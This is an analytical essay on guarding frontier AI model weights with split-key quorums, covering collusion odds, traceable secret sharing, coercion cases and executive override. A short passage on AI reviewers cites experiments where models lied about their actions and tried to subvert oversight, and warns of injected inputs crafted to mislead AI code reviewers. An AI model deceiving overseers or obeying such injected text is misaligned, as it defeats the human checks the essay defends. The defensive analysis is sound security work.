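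IANA chose to ask the officers for their keys. The Register (2020) reported that the officers wrapped the keys in opaque material and posted them in tamper-evident bags, which staff opened only during the ceremony so that each officer could see that the key was still as they had sent it. Staff then signed keys for three quarters at once instead of the usual one, which reduced the need to meet again soon.

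The officers could still refuse, since each decided whether to mail the key, but they could no longer be in the room and had to rely on the broadcast. The episode also showed that ICANN could have drilled the boxes open. The rule requiring three independent outsiders to take part therefore depended on ICANN's willingness to respect it and on the certainty that the world would notice a violation.

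### When safeguards fail together

The root-key ceremony uses several layers of people and locks so that if one proves inadequate, the others will keep the key safe (ICANN, 2020). Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist known for his study of accidents with American nuclear weapons, doubts that redundancy always works this way. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) asks whether hiring more guards makes nuclear sites safer and describes three ways it might not.

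One event or person can defeat several safeguards at once, as when an additional guard turns out to be the insider who lets the thieves in. People may also take less care because they assume somebody else is checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks. An AI company with an impressive quorum, for example, might become careless about copies of the weights on research machines.

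An incident three years later provided something close to a test. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared twelve cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, as part of a programme to retire them. The missiles should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried real nuclear ones. The crew that took the missiles out of storage didn't check properly, and neither did the crew that towed them to the aircraft, the control centre that should have looked up their status, or the crew that loaded them. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which carried the dummy warheads.

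The loaded aircraft stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Louisiana the next morning and stood there for most of the day. For about 36 hours nobody in the Air Force knew that the six weapons were missing.

More than one person took part at nearly every step, so a shortage of people did not cause the failure. Everyone believed the missiles carried dummies, and the strict procedures for nuclear weapons apply only when people think they are handling one. The case fits Sagan's account of common causes well, because a single false belief disabled all the checks at once. It also fits his account of shirking, since each crew could assume that the previous one had looked. But investigators also found that discipline in handling nuclear weapons had been declining for years. A neglected organisation might have failed just as badly with one check as with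 five, and if so, the incident is better evidence of the danger of neglect than of a problem with redundancy.

The way the incident ended is a good reply to Sagan. On the evening of 30 August, a crew at Barksdale came to unload the missiles and realised what they were. A later check had caught what the earlier ones missed, although a day and a half too late. Checks that work also leave much less of a record. Nobody opens an inquiry when a technician tells a colleague that he has the wrong wrench, so the published cases overstate how often the second person fails.

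Research on organisations with few accidents also supports the reply. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where many people watch each landing. They found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. Redundancy works there because the watchers see the deck from different positions, know what a bad landing looks like, and expect no punishment for a false alarm.

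Adding approvers sometimes helps, and it helps most when each one checks something different using separate information. At a root-key ceremony, the internal witness can't easily rely on somebody else to notice deviations from the script, because recording them is her job. At an AI company, one approver might confirm with the requester's manager that the work exists, another might inspect the destination machine, and a third might compare the file's fingerprint with the inventory.

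### What a quorum can copy

A split key reproduces the padlocks and permissive action links well, but almost nothing of what made the second person on a base or a flight deck useful.

| Feature | Where it mattered | In a cryptographic quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can open the lock alone | Padlocks on nuclear stores | Reproduced, until a machine rebuilds the key |
| An essential part is far away | Permissive action links | Reproduced, if a distant holder's share is essential |
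| Others can cancel an action | Missile launch votes | Needs a delay and a way to object |
| The second person can recognise a wrong act | Nuclear weapons, cipher keys | Left to selection and training |
| The second person stays and can stop the work | Nuclear weapons, root-key ceremonies | Needs hardware that stops when an approver withdraws |
| Outsiders can see that people followed the rule | Root-key ceremonies | Left to witnesses, logs and publication |
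| Someone tests whether the rule is in force | The NSA audit | Left to independent auditors |

The root-key ceremony is the closest precedent for a company that wants to build the whole arrangement, since it combines a true threshold with independent holders, witnesses and a public record. But the key never has to leave its device in readable form. The ceremony produces signatures, which are meant to be published and which IANA limits to 21 days each. A quorum that releases the key to a model's weights gives out a secret that doesn't expire, so the approvers can't correct a mistake at the next ceremony. Thirteen people can meet four times a year to sign a few keys, but they can't supervise every researcher who works with a frontier model. A company could reserve the full ceremony for rare acts, such as moving the weights to a new site.

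## How far does a quorum protect against insiders who collude?

Suppose that any three of five holders can rebuild the key to a model's weights, and that each has a 2% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to help steal them. If one holder's corruption makes another's no more likely, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

which is 0.008%, or about one in 13,000. A single custodian would be corrupt 2% of the time, so the quorum is about 260 times safer.

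If there is also a 1% chance that one cause corrupts all five custodians at once, the chance of a corrupt quorum rises to about 1%, some 130 times higher. They might share a grievance against the company, or all plan to leave for the same rival. A single custodian exposed to the same cause would be corrupt about 3% of the time, so the quorum would then be only three times safer than one person.

Both percentages are illustrative, but even a common cause with a probability of one in 13,000 would double the original risk. Adding holders doesn't help, which illustrates Sagan's point about redundancy. If the company required five of nine holders instead, the risk from independent corruption would fall by another factor of 200, but the total would stay at about 1%.

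Holders can also corrupt one another. Suppose there is no common cause of corruption, but any holder who is corrupt from the start approaches all the others, and each honest colleague has a 10% chance of agreeing to help. The chance of a corrupt quorum is then about 0.6%, more than 70 times what it would be if holders became corrupt only independently. The risk is higher because a single corrupt holder can form a quorum by persuading two colleagues, so three holders need not be corrupt from the start.

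### How often insiders act together

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects the largest set of relevant cases. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is based on 2,402 usable survey responses from 143 countries and territories. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. All the cases involve people who used their jobs to enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's resources.

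| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $1.6 million |

Nearly half the cases involved more than one person. In the independent version of the example above, only 4% of groups with a corrupt member would contain a second one. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an employee in a large firm can approach far more people than a holder with four colleagues can. ACFE also counts outsiders as perpetrators, though other employees were the most common accomplices (48%), ahead of vendors (29%) and customers (11%). Still, the gap is wide enough that 0.008% looks like a poor estimate for people who work together every day.

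The losses are harder to interpret. ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can bypass controls together. Large frauds may also need more people, or examiners who had to choose their largest case may have tended to choose one with several perpetrators. An effective two-signature rule can also raise the proportion of frauds that involve collusion, because a lone thief may give up and never appear in the statistics.

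Older research found less collusion. In 2012, researchers at the CERT Insider Threat Center at Carnegie Mellon University reported that most of the fraud cases they studied in American financial firms involved no collusion. Insiders who did collude usually worked with someone outside the firm. A quorum protects much better against that kind of collusion, because an outside accomplice has no share.

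Fraud is an imperfect guide to the theft of weights. A typical case in ACFE's survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, which gave colleagues and auditors many chances to notice, while a thief has to copy a model only once. Fraudsters want money, but someone might steal weights out of loyalty to a foreign state or a belief that everyone should have them. The survey also covers only frauds that examiners investigated. Its most useful finding for a company with a quorum is probably that a dishonest employee often has help.

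### Why a private quorum leaves no trace

In the earlier two-out-of-three example, the key was 7 and the holders had the shares (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). If the first two holders copy their shares and combine them at home, they get 7. Their original shares stay where they were, and no company system records anything. Any other pair would have got the same number, so if the key later turns up for sale, it doesn't show who combined their shares.

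The two holders now also know the whole line, so they can work out that the third holder's share is (3, 5). Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, note that a quorum can do this in many common systems, and so can frame innocent colleagues by selling those colleagues' shares. A company that found (3, 5) in a buyer's possession would therefore have no good reason to accuse the third holder.

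The thieves still need the encrypted file, so the company is most likely to catch them through its controls on copying that file. Those controls help less if one of the thieves already has a legitimate reason to move backups.

If the key stays in a monitored device that acts only on signed requests, holders cannot combine their shares in private. Three corrupt holders can still approve a theft, but their approvals are logged. If the device also waits a day before releasing anything, the other two holders can see the request and raise the alarm. This protection works only if no quorum of holders can edit the log and somebody reads it.

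The log is more convincing if the approvals show who gave them. Boneh and colleagues describe accountable threshold signatures, in which every signature securely identifies the people who made it. In many other threshold schemes, the signature looks the same whichever quorum produced it. Accountable signatures cannot stop a corrupt quorum, and they identify only whose signing keys were used. They also don't help if the same people hold shares of the decryption key, because they can use those shares without signing anything.

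### Tracing holders who sell their shares

Other cryptographic schemes try to identify dishonest holders from what they sell. In 2021, Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing. In their model, a holder may sell some information computed from a share rather than the whole share, and the buyer has a program that combines these pieces. An investigator who obtains the pieces and the program can identify at least one seller and produce evidence that a court could examine.

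Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, gave the investigator less to work with. The investigator gets only a box of the kind described earlier, which holds the sellers' shares and needs other shares to work. The investigator can only feed it inputs and observe its outputs.

A simple case shows why this can be enough. Suppose any three of five shares can reconstruct the key, and the box contains the first two holders' shares. An investigator with test copies of all five shares enters them one at a time. The box outputs the key when given the third, fourth or fifth share, because each completes a quorum. It fails when given the first or second, because it already contains them, and these failures identify the sellers. The published schemes use subtler tests, partly because a box may work only some of the time.

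A company with a few holders could use such a scheme. Hoffmann writes in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* that shares in the 2021 construction grow with the square of the secret's length, and that the 2024 constructions are the first practical ones. Even under the 2021 construction, a share of a 256-bit secret would be roughly 65,000 bits, or eight kilobytes, which fits on a memory card. The 2024 schemes handle only threshold rules, but Farràs and Guiot extended tracing to general access structures, as did Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*. In principle, tracing can therefore work with a rule such as one officer plus two executives.

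The assumptions are a bigger problem. An investigator can get the box only if a buyer turns informer or loses it. The dealer must also have issued valid shares, which earlier schemes assume, as Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) point out. A box that stores earlier queries can also detect a series of tests and stop responding. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for boxes with such a memory.

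Most importantly, these schemes trace only groups too small to open the weights by themselves. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026), which extends the idea to quantum information, explains that a coalition that meets the threshold can rebuild the secret and leak it, and the secret cannot be used to trace them. In a three-of-five scheme, tracing may therefore deter one or two holders from selling shares to a patient buyer, but it does nothing to deter three holders who meet privately and sell the key.

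Boneh and colleagues address collusion by a full quorum in threshold decryption, where the holders never rebuild the key. Each holder uses a share of the key to calculate part of the decrypted message, and a separate program combines the parts. If a quorum sells a program that can decrypt messages, the researchers' method can trace it to at least one of the holders who made it.

Boneh and colleagues designed this tracing for uses such as encrypted mempools, where blockchain transactions stay secret until the network finalises them. New transactions arrive constantly, so a dishonest buyer wants his own decryption program. The researchers acknowledge that sellers could avoid the tracing by running an anonymous decryption service instead of selling a program. They expect buyers of blockchain secrets to dislike that option, because the sellers would read each message first and could profit from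 it themselves.

That argument is much weaker for model weights, because a thief needs to decrypt only one file. The corrupt holders can decrypt it themselves and hand over the readable weights, which contain nothing derived from their shares. The method therefore protects a stream of short-lived secrets much better than it protects a model.

### Giving colluders a reason to betray one another

Secret sharing with snitching, which Stefan Dziembowski and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses collusion in private. *Strong Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that any unauthorized reconstruction produces a proof that some holder took part. The proof goes to a "judge", a program on a blockchain that takes money from the guilty holder. This works even if the colluders use secure multi-party computation instead of showing each other their shares.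 The 2025 version also covers colluders who rely on a third party they all trust.

The guarantee holds only if there is no large coalition of people who trust one another. That assumption may be reasonable for anonymous blockchain operators, but in a company that requires three approvals, three old friends could defeat the quorum. The spy John Walker recruited a friend and relatives, who had reasons beyond money not to betray him.

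The penalty also has to outweigh the bribe. If a buyer offered three holders $30 million to split among them, a $1 million deposit from each would deter nobody who cared only about money. Prison would deter most people more than a lost deposit, but a court would have to accept the proof, and the holder would have to be within its reach.

Rational secret sharing addresses the opposite of collusion, which is selfish holders refusing to combine their shares. Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague proposed it in 2004 for holders who all want to learn a secret and would each prefer that the others didn't. A selfish holder does at least as well by withholding her share. If the others send theirs, she learns the secret alone, and if they don't, sending hers would not have helped her. Everyone reasons this way, so nobody sends a share and nobody learns the secret.

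A fixed number of rounds doesn't help, because everyone would withhold their share in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague's solution, for three or more holders, makes the number of rounds random. Most rounds reveal nothing, nobody knows in advance which one will reveal the secret, and the exchange stops for good if anyone cheats. Anyone who withholds a share therefore risks never learning the secret.

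The method assumes that holders act from self-interest, want the secret and would prefer to be the only one who has it. But an executive approving a colleague's request usually has no use for the key. The company worries that corrupt holders will cooperate too easily, and a protocol that helps selfish people exchange shares fairly would be at least as useful to thieves who don't trust one another.

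### Separate teams

Cryptography can do little about a full quorum that wants to collude, so protection depends heavily on whom the company chooses as holders. In the opening example, one cause could corrupt all five holders. Suppose instead that each team has an independent 1% chance of something corrupting all its holders, in addition to each holder's individual 2% chance of being corrupted.

| Where the five holders work | Chance that at least three are corrupt |
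|---|---|
| All in one team | 1.01% |
| Three in one team, two in another | 1.07% |
| Two, two and one | 0.15% |
| Five different teams | 0.03% |

Splitting the holders into teams of three and two is slightly worse than keeping them in one team. The larger team is still a quorum, and trouble in the second team gives the thieves another way to reach three. Splitting helps when no team can supply a quorum by itself.

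Naming roles in the rule can have the same effect. Take the earlier company with two security officers and four executives, and suppose a 1% common cause corrupts all four executives. If any three of the six people can release the key, the chance of a corrupt quorum is about 1%. If the rule requires one officer and two executives, the chance is 0.05%, because the executives still need a corrupt officer. The added complexity is worthwhile if the officers are independent of the executives.

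The table assumes that teams fail independently, which is optimistic for people who share an employer, an office and perhaps a view about what should happen to the model. Choosing holders who rarely work together at least makes it more awkward for one to ask another to collude.

### Rotation

Rotating approval duties, as NIST recommends, breaks up established partnerships and prevents a requester from cultivating the same approver for years. In ACFE's survey, organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays had a median loss of $65,000 and caught frauds after eight months, compared with $128,000 and twelve months for the others.

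Part of that difference may come from other controls. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 32% had job rotation or compulsory holidays, compared with only 8% of smaller ones, which also lacked many other protections. Rotation also works against fraud partly because a replacement sees the books and notices problems. But the replacement for someone who has copied a model may find nothing unusual.

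With key shares, rotation can even increase the risk. Suppose a company passes the same five cards to new holders each year, and corrupt holders keep copies. After three sets of holders, 15 people have had a share, and the chance that copies of at least three different cards are in corrupt hands is 0.19%, about 24 times the figure for one set. If the company deals new shares at each change, old copies can't be combined with new ones, and the chance is about 0.02%. Rotating the right to approve requests on a monitored device creates no extra copies, so it is the better option.

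### Rewards for reporting

People who decline to join a conspiracy are often a company's best source of information about it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The evidence on whether paying for tips helps is mixed. The 14% of organisations that offered rewards found frauds after eight months, compared with twelve elsewhere, but their median loss was only 7% lower.

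Even occasional reporting makes recruitment dangerous. Suppose a corrupt holder needs two of her four colleagues and approaches them one at a time, and each agrees with probability 10%. If those who refuse keep quiet, she succeeds about 5% of the time and is never reported. If each colleague has a 50% chance of reporting her, she succeeds 2.3% of the time, and someone reports her 93% of the time. If that chance is 20%, someone still reports her 58% of the time. These probabilities are invented too, and a careful recruiter would start with the colleague she trusts most.

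A holder who is asked to collude needs a way to report it outside the chain of command, since the recruiter may be her manager. The company can also announce that it will occasionally stage such requests as tests. Loyal holders then have a reason to report every request, and corrupt holders can't be sure that any request is real.

### When every approver asks the same AI

Approvers can fail together without any of them being corrupt. If three people each have a 10% chance of missing a problem with a request, and they judge independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If all three instead accept the verdict of an AI reviewer that misses the problem 2% of the time, each approver misses it one-fifth as often, but the group fails 20 times as often.

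Thiergart and colleagues warn of inputs designed to compromise AI systems that review code. A malicious requester could put such text in a request, which might mislead the AI reviewer in the same way for every approver.

An AI reviewer might also have aims of its own. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that organisations should treat AI models with access to sensitive systems as potential insider threats. It cites experiments in which models lied about their actions and tried to subvert oversight, but cautions that models may not behave this way once deployed. Either way, it would be unwise to have a model review requests for its own weights or those of a closely related model. A company that uses AI reviewers could have at least one approver read the original request and reach a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

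## What happens when a whole group of key holders is coerced?

A holder who would never agree to steal a model may still give up her share to protect her family or her job. A colluder has to find willing partners, but someone who uses threats or authority can coerce several holders at once if they have the same manager, employer or government.

### Forcing an approval and forcing a refusal

A coercer must control an authorised set to force the release of a key, but only a blocking set to prevent it. In the earlier example of a company with two security officers and four executives, where a release takes one officer and two executives, a coercer needs three people to force a release but only the two officers to prevent one. A forced release is usually worse, because the company can't recall the weights. A forced refusal normally ends when the coercion stops, unless the coercer makes a blocking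 set destroy its shares.

The source of the pressure matters too. Criminals have to work quickly and in secret, and their victims want the police to find out. A government can give its order in writing, keep it in force for years and prosecute anyone who disobeys, and the holders may be right to obey. A manager may not need to threaten the holders, because they know the manager decides their pay.

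### Counting the points of pressure

A company can estimate its exposure by sorting the holders into compartments, groups of people exposed to the same pressure:

1. For each holder, list every manager above her, her employer, the places where she lives and works, and every government that can give orders to her or her employer.
2. Put all the holders who have an entry in common into one compartment. Most holders will belong to several.
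3. Find the smallest number of compartments that together contain an authorised set. This is how many separate pressures a coercer needs to force a release.
4. Find the smallest number that together contain a blocking set. This is how many a coercer needs to prevent one.

Ten compartments make only 1,023 combinations, so a short program can check them all.

Suppose five people hold one share of a key each, any three can release it, and all five report to the same manager. Someone who coerces that manager can use them to pressure enough holders to release the key. Requiring all five to approve would not fix this, because the manager has authority over all of them.

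Different job titles may not help either. Suppose the two officers report to the head of security, while the four executives and the head of security report to the chief executive. The chief executive can then put pressure on all six key holders, so one person could force a release. Counting only direct managers would wrongly suggest that it takes two.

Spreading people across sites can raise the number, but it has a cost. Here are three ways to place the same six people under the same rule:

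| Placement of officers (O) and executives (E) | Sites needed to force a release | Sites needed to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| O₁, E₁, E₂ at one site; O₂, E₃, E₄ at another | 1 | 2 |
| Both officers at one site; all four executives at another | 2 | 1 |
| O₁, E₁ at one site; O₂, E₂ at a second; E₃, E₄ at a third | 2 | 2 |

With only two sites, the company has to choose which danger to accept. If the holders at one site can't release the key alone, then by definition the holders at the other can block. More generally, suppose the holders fall into m compartments that don't overlap, and that forcing a release takes at least a of them and preventing one takes at least b. Then

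a + b ≤ m + 1.

Any a − 1 of the m compartments fall short of an authorised set, so the remaining b = m − a + 1 can block access. A company that wants to withstand pressure on any one compartment, whether to grant access or to block it, needs a and b to be at least 2, and therefore needs at least three compartments.

The count doesn't measure how hard each pressure is to apply. A chief executive can pressure six subordinates in one meeting, while a criminal may have to visit each of them at home.

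### Two families in one night

On 19 December 2004, armed robbers abducted two Northern Bank employees and their families, one household at Poleglass, on the outskirts of Belfast, and the other at Loughinisland, some 20 miles away. By threatening to harm the families, they forced the two employees to deliver about £26.5 million the next day, then released everyone. The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which gave this account to the British and Irish governments, concluded that the Provisional IRA was responsible, which the IRA denied.

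The commission didn't explain why the robbers took two employees. A commentator quoted in the Sun Journal that month thought the robbers probably targeted these two because the vault had two sets of combinations, "so no one person has the knowledge". If he was right, the bank had a two-person rule, and the robbers satisfied it by taking both people.

The rule would still have made the crime harder, because the robbers had to control two households instead of one, but two is a small number for an organised group that has planned for months. The commission also counted other bank employees among the victims, because they feared the same treatment. An AI company that publishes its key holders' names, as IANA does, would have to consider their families' safety.

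### Shares that somebody else controlled

Requiring a set number of key holders to approve an action is reliable only if the record of who controls each share is accurate. The Ronin bridge, which moved cryptocurrency between two blockchains, paid out when five of nine computers called validators had signed. Sky Mavis, the company behind the bridge, ran four of the nine. In March 2022, thieves obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token tied to the dollar.

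According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the thieves compromised one Sky Mavis employee and used that access to reach the company's four validators. They also got the fifth signature through Sky Mavis, because the Axie DAO, a separate organisation, had allowed the company to sign for its validator in November 2021 to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access.

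Although this was a hack rather than coercion, anyone who could compel Sky Mavis would have had the same five signatures. On paper, a theft required the validators of two organisations, but Sky Mavis alone could produce all five signatures.

Ronin blamed the small number of validators and planned to have more than 100 eventually. More validators help only if different organisations run them and keep control of them. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the company originally chose a threshold of five of nine because some validators lagged behind the blockchain. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, so any two validators could stop withdrawals just by lagging, whereas before it took five.

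At Multichain, another bridge, one person had control. In a Singapore lawsuit, a customer claimed that Multichain's terms had promised a system "incapable of one-person control". The system used multi-party computation, but the machines that shared the work all ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the company as saying that Chinese police took the chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May 2023. By the company's account, the machines' operators then found that their access keys no longer worked, and nobody else could log in.

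Engineers regained access on 4 June using information on Zhaojun's home computer, according to The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China*. On 7 July somebody moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. Multichain, which has since closed, said that Zhaojun's sister then transferred the remaining $220 million to wallets she controlled, and that police detained her as well.

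One cloud account was thus a blocking set and apparently also an authorised set. Much of this story comes from interested parties. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, Mohamed Faizal (2024) assessed the customer's damages after the defendants failed to appear, but made no finding on the merits. It remains unclear who took the money on 7 July. Multichain's admission about the cloud account is more credible because it contradicted what the company had reportedly promised.

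A company that applies the grouping method should therefore also list, for each share, everyone who can log in to the device that stores it, switch that device off, or sign on the holder's behalf.

### One letter to one company

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company's most advanced models. His main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared foreign military intelligence services might use the models, and that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic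 disobeyed.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern and that the order covered the company's own foreign-national employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. It couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for all of them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that it also cut off its foreign staff.

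Lawyers disputed whether Lutnick had the authority. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", mainly because customers who send questions to a model never receive the model itself. A customer sued on 23 June. Four members of Congress wrote to ask for the legal and factual basis for the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of the bureau in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

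The order took effect at once, without a court ruling. Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one exempting Anthropic's foreign-national employees from the restriction on Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, which had been offline for 18 days.

The published accounts don't mention a quorum, so the effect on one has to be inferred. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that giving employees access to the weights probably counts as a release of technology, so a foreign holder who helped to open the weights and could then read them would be at risk. The risk to a holder who only contributes a share is less clear, because a share alone reveals nothing and the regulator has said that potential access is not a release. A company with 90 minutes to decide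 and under threat of prosecution would probably exclude both kinds of holder.

Suppose any three of five holders can release a key, and three of the five are foreign nationals. If the company excludes those three to comply with a government order, the other two can't rebuild the key, even though every share is intact. If only two holders are foreign nationals, the other three can still release the key, but any one of them can now block the release. The company could issue new key shares to Americans only, but then every holder would be subject to the same government.

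An order to hand over a model would need a different legal basis from an order to withhold one. But the government could still serve it on the same company, and it would reach every key holder on the company's staff.

### Remedies that create new vetoes

If one required share is held outside the company, a coercer must reach two employers instead of one, and the chief executive can no longer force a release by putting pressure on staff. But a single outside holder can stop every release by refusing, falling ill or demanding something in return. If there are three outside holders and any two are enough, none of them can do this alone. Outside holders must also keep their shares to themselves. The Axie DAO failed to do this when it let the company it was supposed to check sign on its behalf because the company was busy.

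Spreading holders across countries is less effective than it looks. Suppose holders live in the United States, Britain and Japan, and those in any two countries can release the key. The British and Japanese holders are all foreign to the United States, so one American order could exclude both groups, leaving too few holders to release the key. If all the holders work for the same American company, an order to that company reaches all three groups. A forced release is harder if the foreign holders work for independent organisations, because no one government can easily compel people in two countries. But the British and Japanese governments can also forbid their own residents to take part.

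Delay works best against criminals, who must keep control of their hostages until it ends. The Northern Bank robbers held families hostage from Sunday until after the robbery on Monday. A compulsory three-day wait would have given the police more time, though it might also have kept the families captive for longer. Hardware must enforce the wait without exceptions, because a coercer would make the key holders use any exception.

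Someone also has to monitor the queue of pending requests. Ronin discovered its theft six days later, when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. With a waiting period, the money would still have been there and the withdrawal would have worked, so the period might have ended before anyone noticed the pending theft. Whoever monitors the queue needs the power to cancel requests, which adds another veto. If a government is coercing the key holders, the delay mainly gives the company time to go to court. During an outage, the delay keeps the company from accessing its own model.

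A company could store the shares in a guarded building so that holders can't be forced to surrender them at home. It could also have each holder spend a few minutes alone with a guard who asks whether anyone is threatening her. The Northern Bank case suggests that these measures have limits. The money was at the bank's headquarters, and the two employees still delivered it because they feared for their families. Storing the shares in one building also lets whoever runs it lock the holders out.

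A duress signal lets a threatened holder ask for help unnoticed, for example by entering a second PIN that appears to work but alerts the security team. It works well with a compulsory delay, because every request then shows the same waiting message whether or not somebody has raised an alarm. But a coercer who knows about the second PIN can demand both numbers, and a holder whose children are hostages may not dare to use it. Holders will also sometimes enter the duress PIN by mistake. If each request takes three PINs and this happens once in every thousand entries, 10,000 requests produce about 30 false alarms. To catch one real case among them, the security team has to take every alarm seriously. Any holder can also stop a release by raising a false alarm on purpose.

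Such signals do little against a lawful order, because whoever receives the alarm must obey the order too. Public warnings may also fail. Multichain told its users for weeks that it had lost contact with its chief executive, and later said local laws and regulations had kept it from disclosing his detention.

### What research on coercion can hide

Cryptographers have studied coercion most closely in electronic voting. In 2005 Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed a system in which a threatened voter gives the coercer a fake credential. Votes cast with it look normal but aren't counted, and the voter casts a real vote in private. This works because the coercer sees only the total and can't detect one missing vote among thousands. But someone who coerces a quorum can tell immediately if a holder has entered a false share, because the file doesn't decrypt.

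Deniable encryption, which Ran Canetti and colleagues introduced in 1997, lets people forced to explain an encrypted message claim convincingly that it contained something else. A company could try something similar by having the duress shares open a weaker decoy model. But the coercer knows what a frontier model can do, and could compare the decoy's answers with those of the public service.

In 2012, Hristo Bojinov and colleagues used a computer game to teach people a sequence that they could perform but not consciously recall. A person can't reveal such a secret under threat, but a coercer can still force her to log in. The method therefore suits a guarded entrance better than a laptop at home.

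Concealment may be more useful when a coercer has told a holder to refuse. If any three of five holders can approve a request and the hardware doesn't reveal which three did, a threatened holder can approve in secret and let the coercer believe the others did it. But a company that hides its approvers this way gives up the record of who approved what, which it needs to catch holders who collude.

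## Can executives override a quorum that cryptography enforces?

An executive rarely needs force or threats to get an approval, because employees generally have to follow her instructions. Executive override is the use of that authority to obtain, replace or bypass a required approval. In the earlier example of a company with two security officers and four executives, releasing the key to a model's weights requires approval from one officer and two executives. Here, the chief executive is one of the four and has the support of a second, but both officers refuse.

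### Five ways around a refusal

An executive can order the officers who hold key shares to approve access. The cryptography does not protect against this, because an officer's share works the same way whether he approves freely or under pressure.

She can dismiss both officers and appoint new ones. The cryptography helps here, because the new officers have no shares, and all four executives together still know nothing about the key. But it helps only if nobody else can use the old shares. If an officer's share is on a company smart card, the company will ask for the card back on his last day, and if the IT department can reset the PIN, his successor can approve the request that afternoon. If neither officer's share can be used without him, their veto survives dismissal, and if both refuse to cooperate, the company is permanently locked out of its own model.

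Executives can get around the quorum by encrypting the next model under a new key and giving no share of it to the officers who hold shares of the current one. They can't remove those officers from the existing key by passing a resolution, because splitting it again requires either the whole key or an authorised set of shares. But frontier developers release new models every few months, so a rule that covers only existing files soon protects little of value.

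An executive can bypass the quorum by directing the administrators who run the system, since the program that supplies the key to the servers does so without any key holder's approval. She can also use another copy of the weights, such as an overlooked checkpoint or one that a business partner runs.

| Form of override | Does the mathematics block it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering holders to approve | No | Holders must be free to refuse |
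| Replacing holders who refuse | Yes, for an existing key | Nobody else can use the refusers' shares |
| Changing the rule | Yes, for an existing key, unless an authorised set agrees | Later models must come under the same rule |
| Directing administrators | No | Protected hardware must run only programs that the quorum has approved |
| Using another copy | No | There must be no other usable copy |

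The mathematics blocks someone who has authority but too few shares. An executive who can get the shares, or doesn't need them, is unaffected.

### Finding someone who will say yes

On 20 October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Cox had refused to drop his demand for recordings of the president's conversations. Richardson resigned rather than carry out the order. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The order then went to the third in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, who dismissed Cox. Bork believed the president was entitled to give the order, and later said Richardson and Ruckelshaus had urged him to stay so that the Justice Department would still have a leader.

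Nixon needed only one willing official to fire the Watergate special prosecutor, so he could keep asking until someone agreed. A requester can do the same with a safety team if any one member can approve access. A split key can prevent this at the first refusal, provided the person who refuses holds a share needed to rebuild the key and keeps it after leaving the job.

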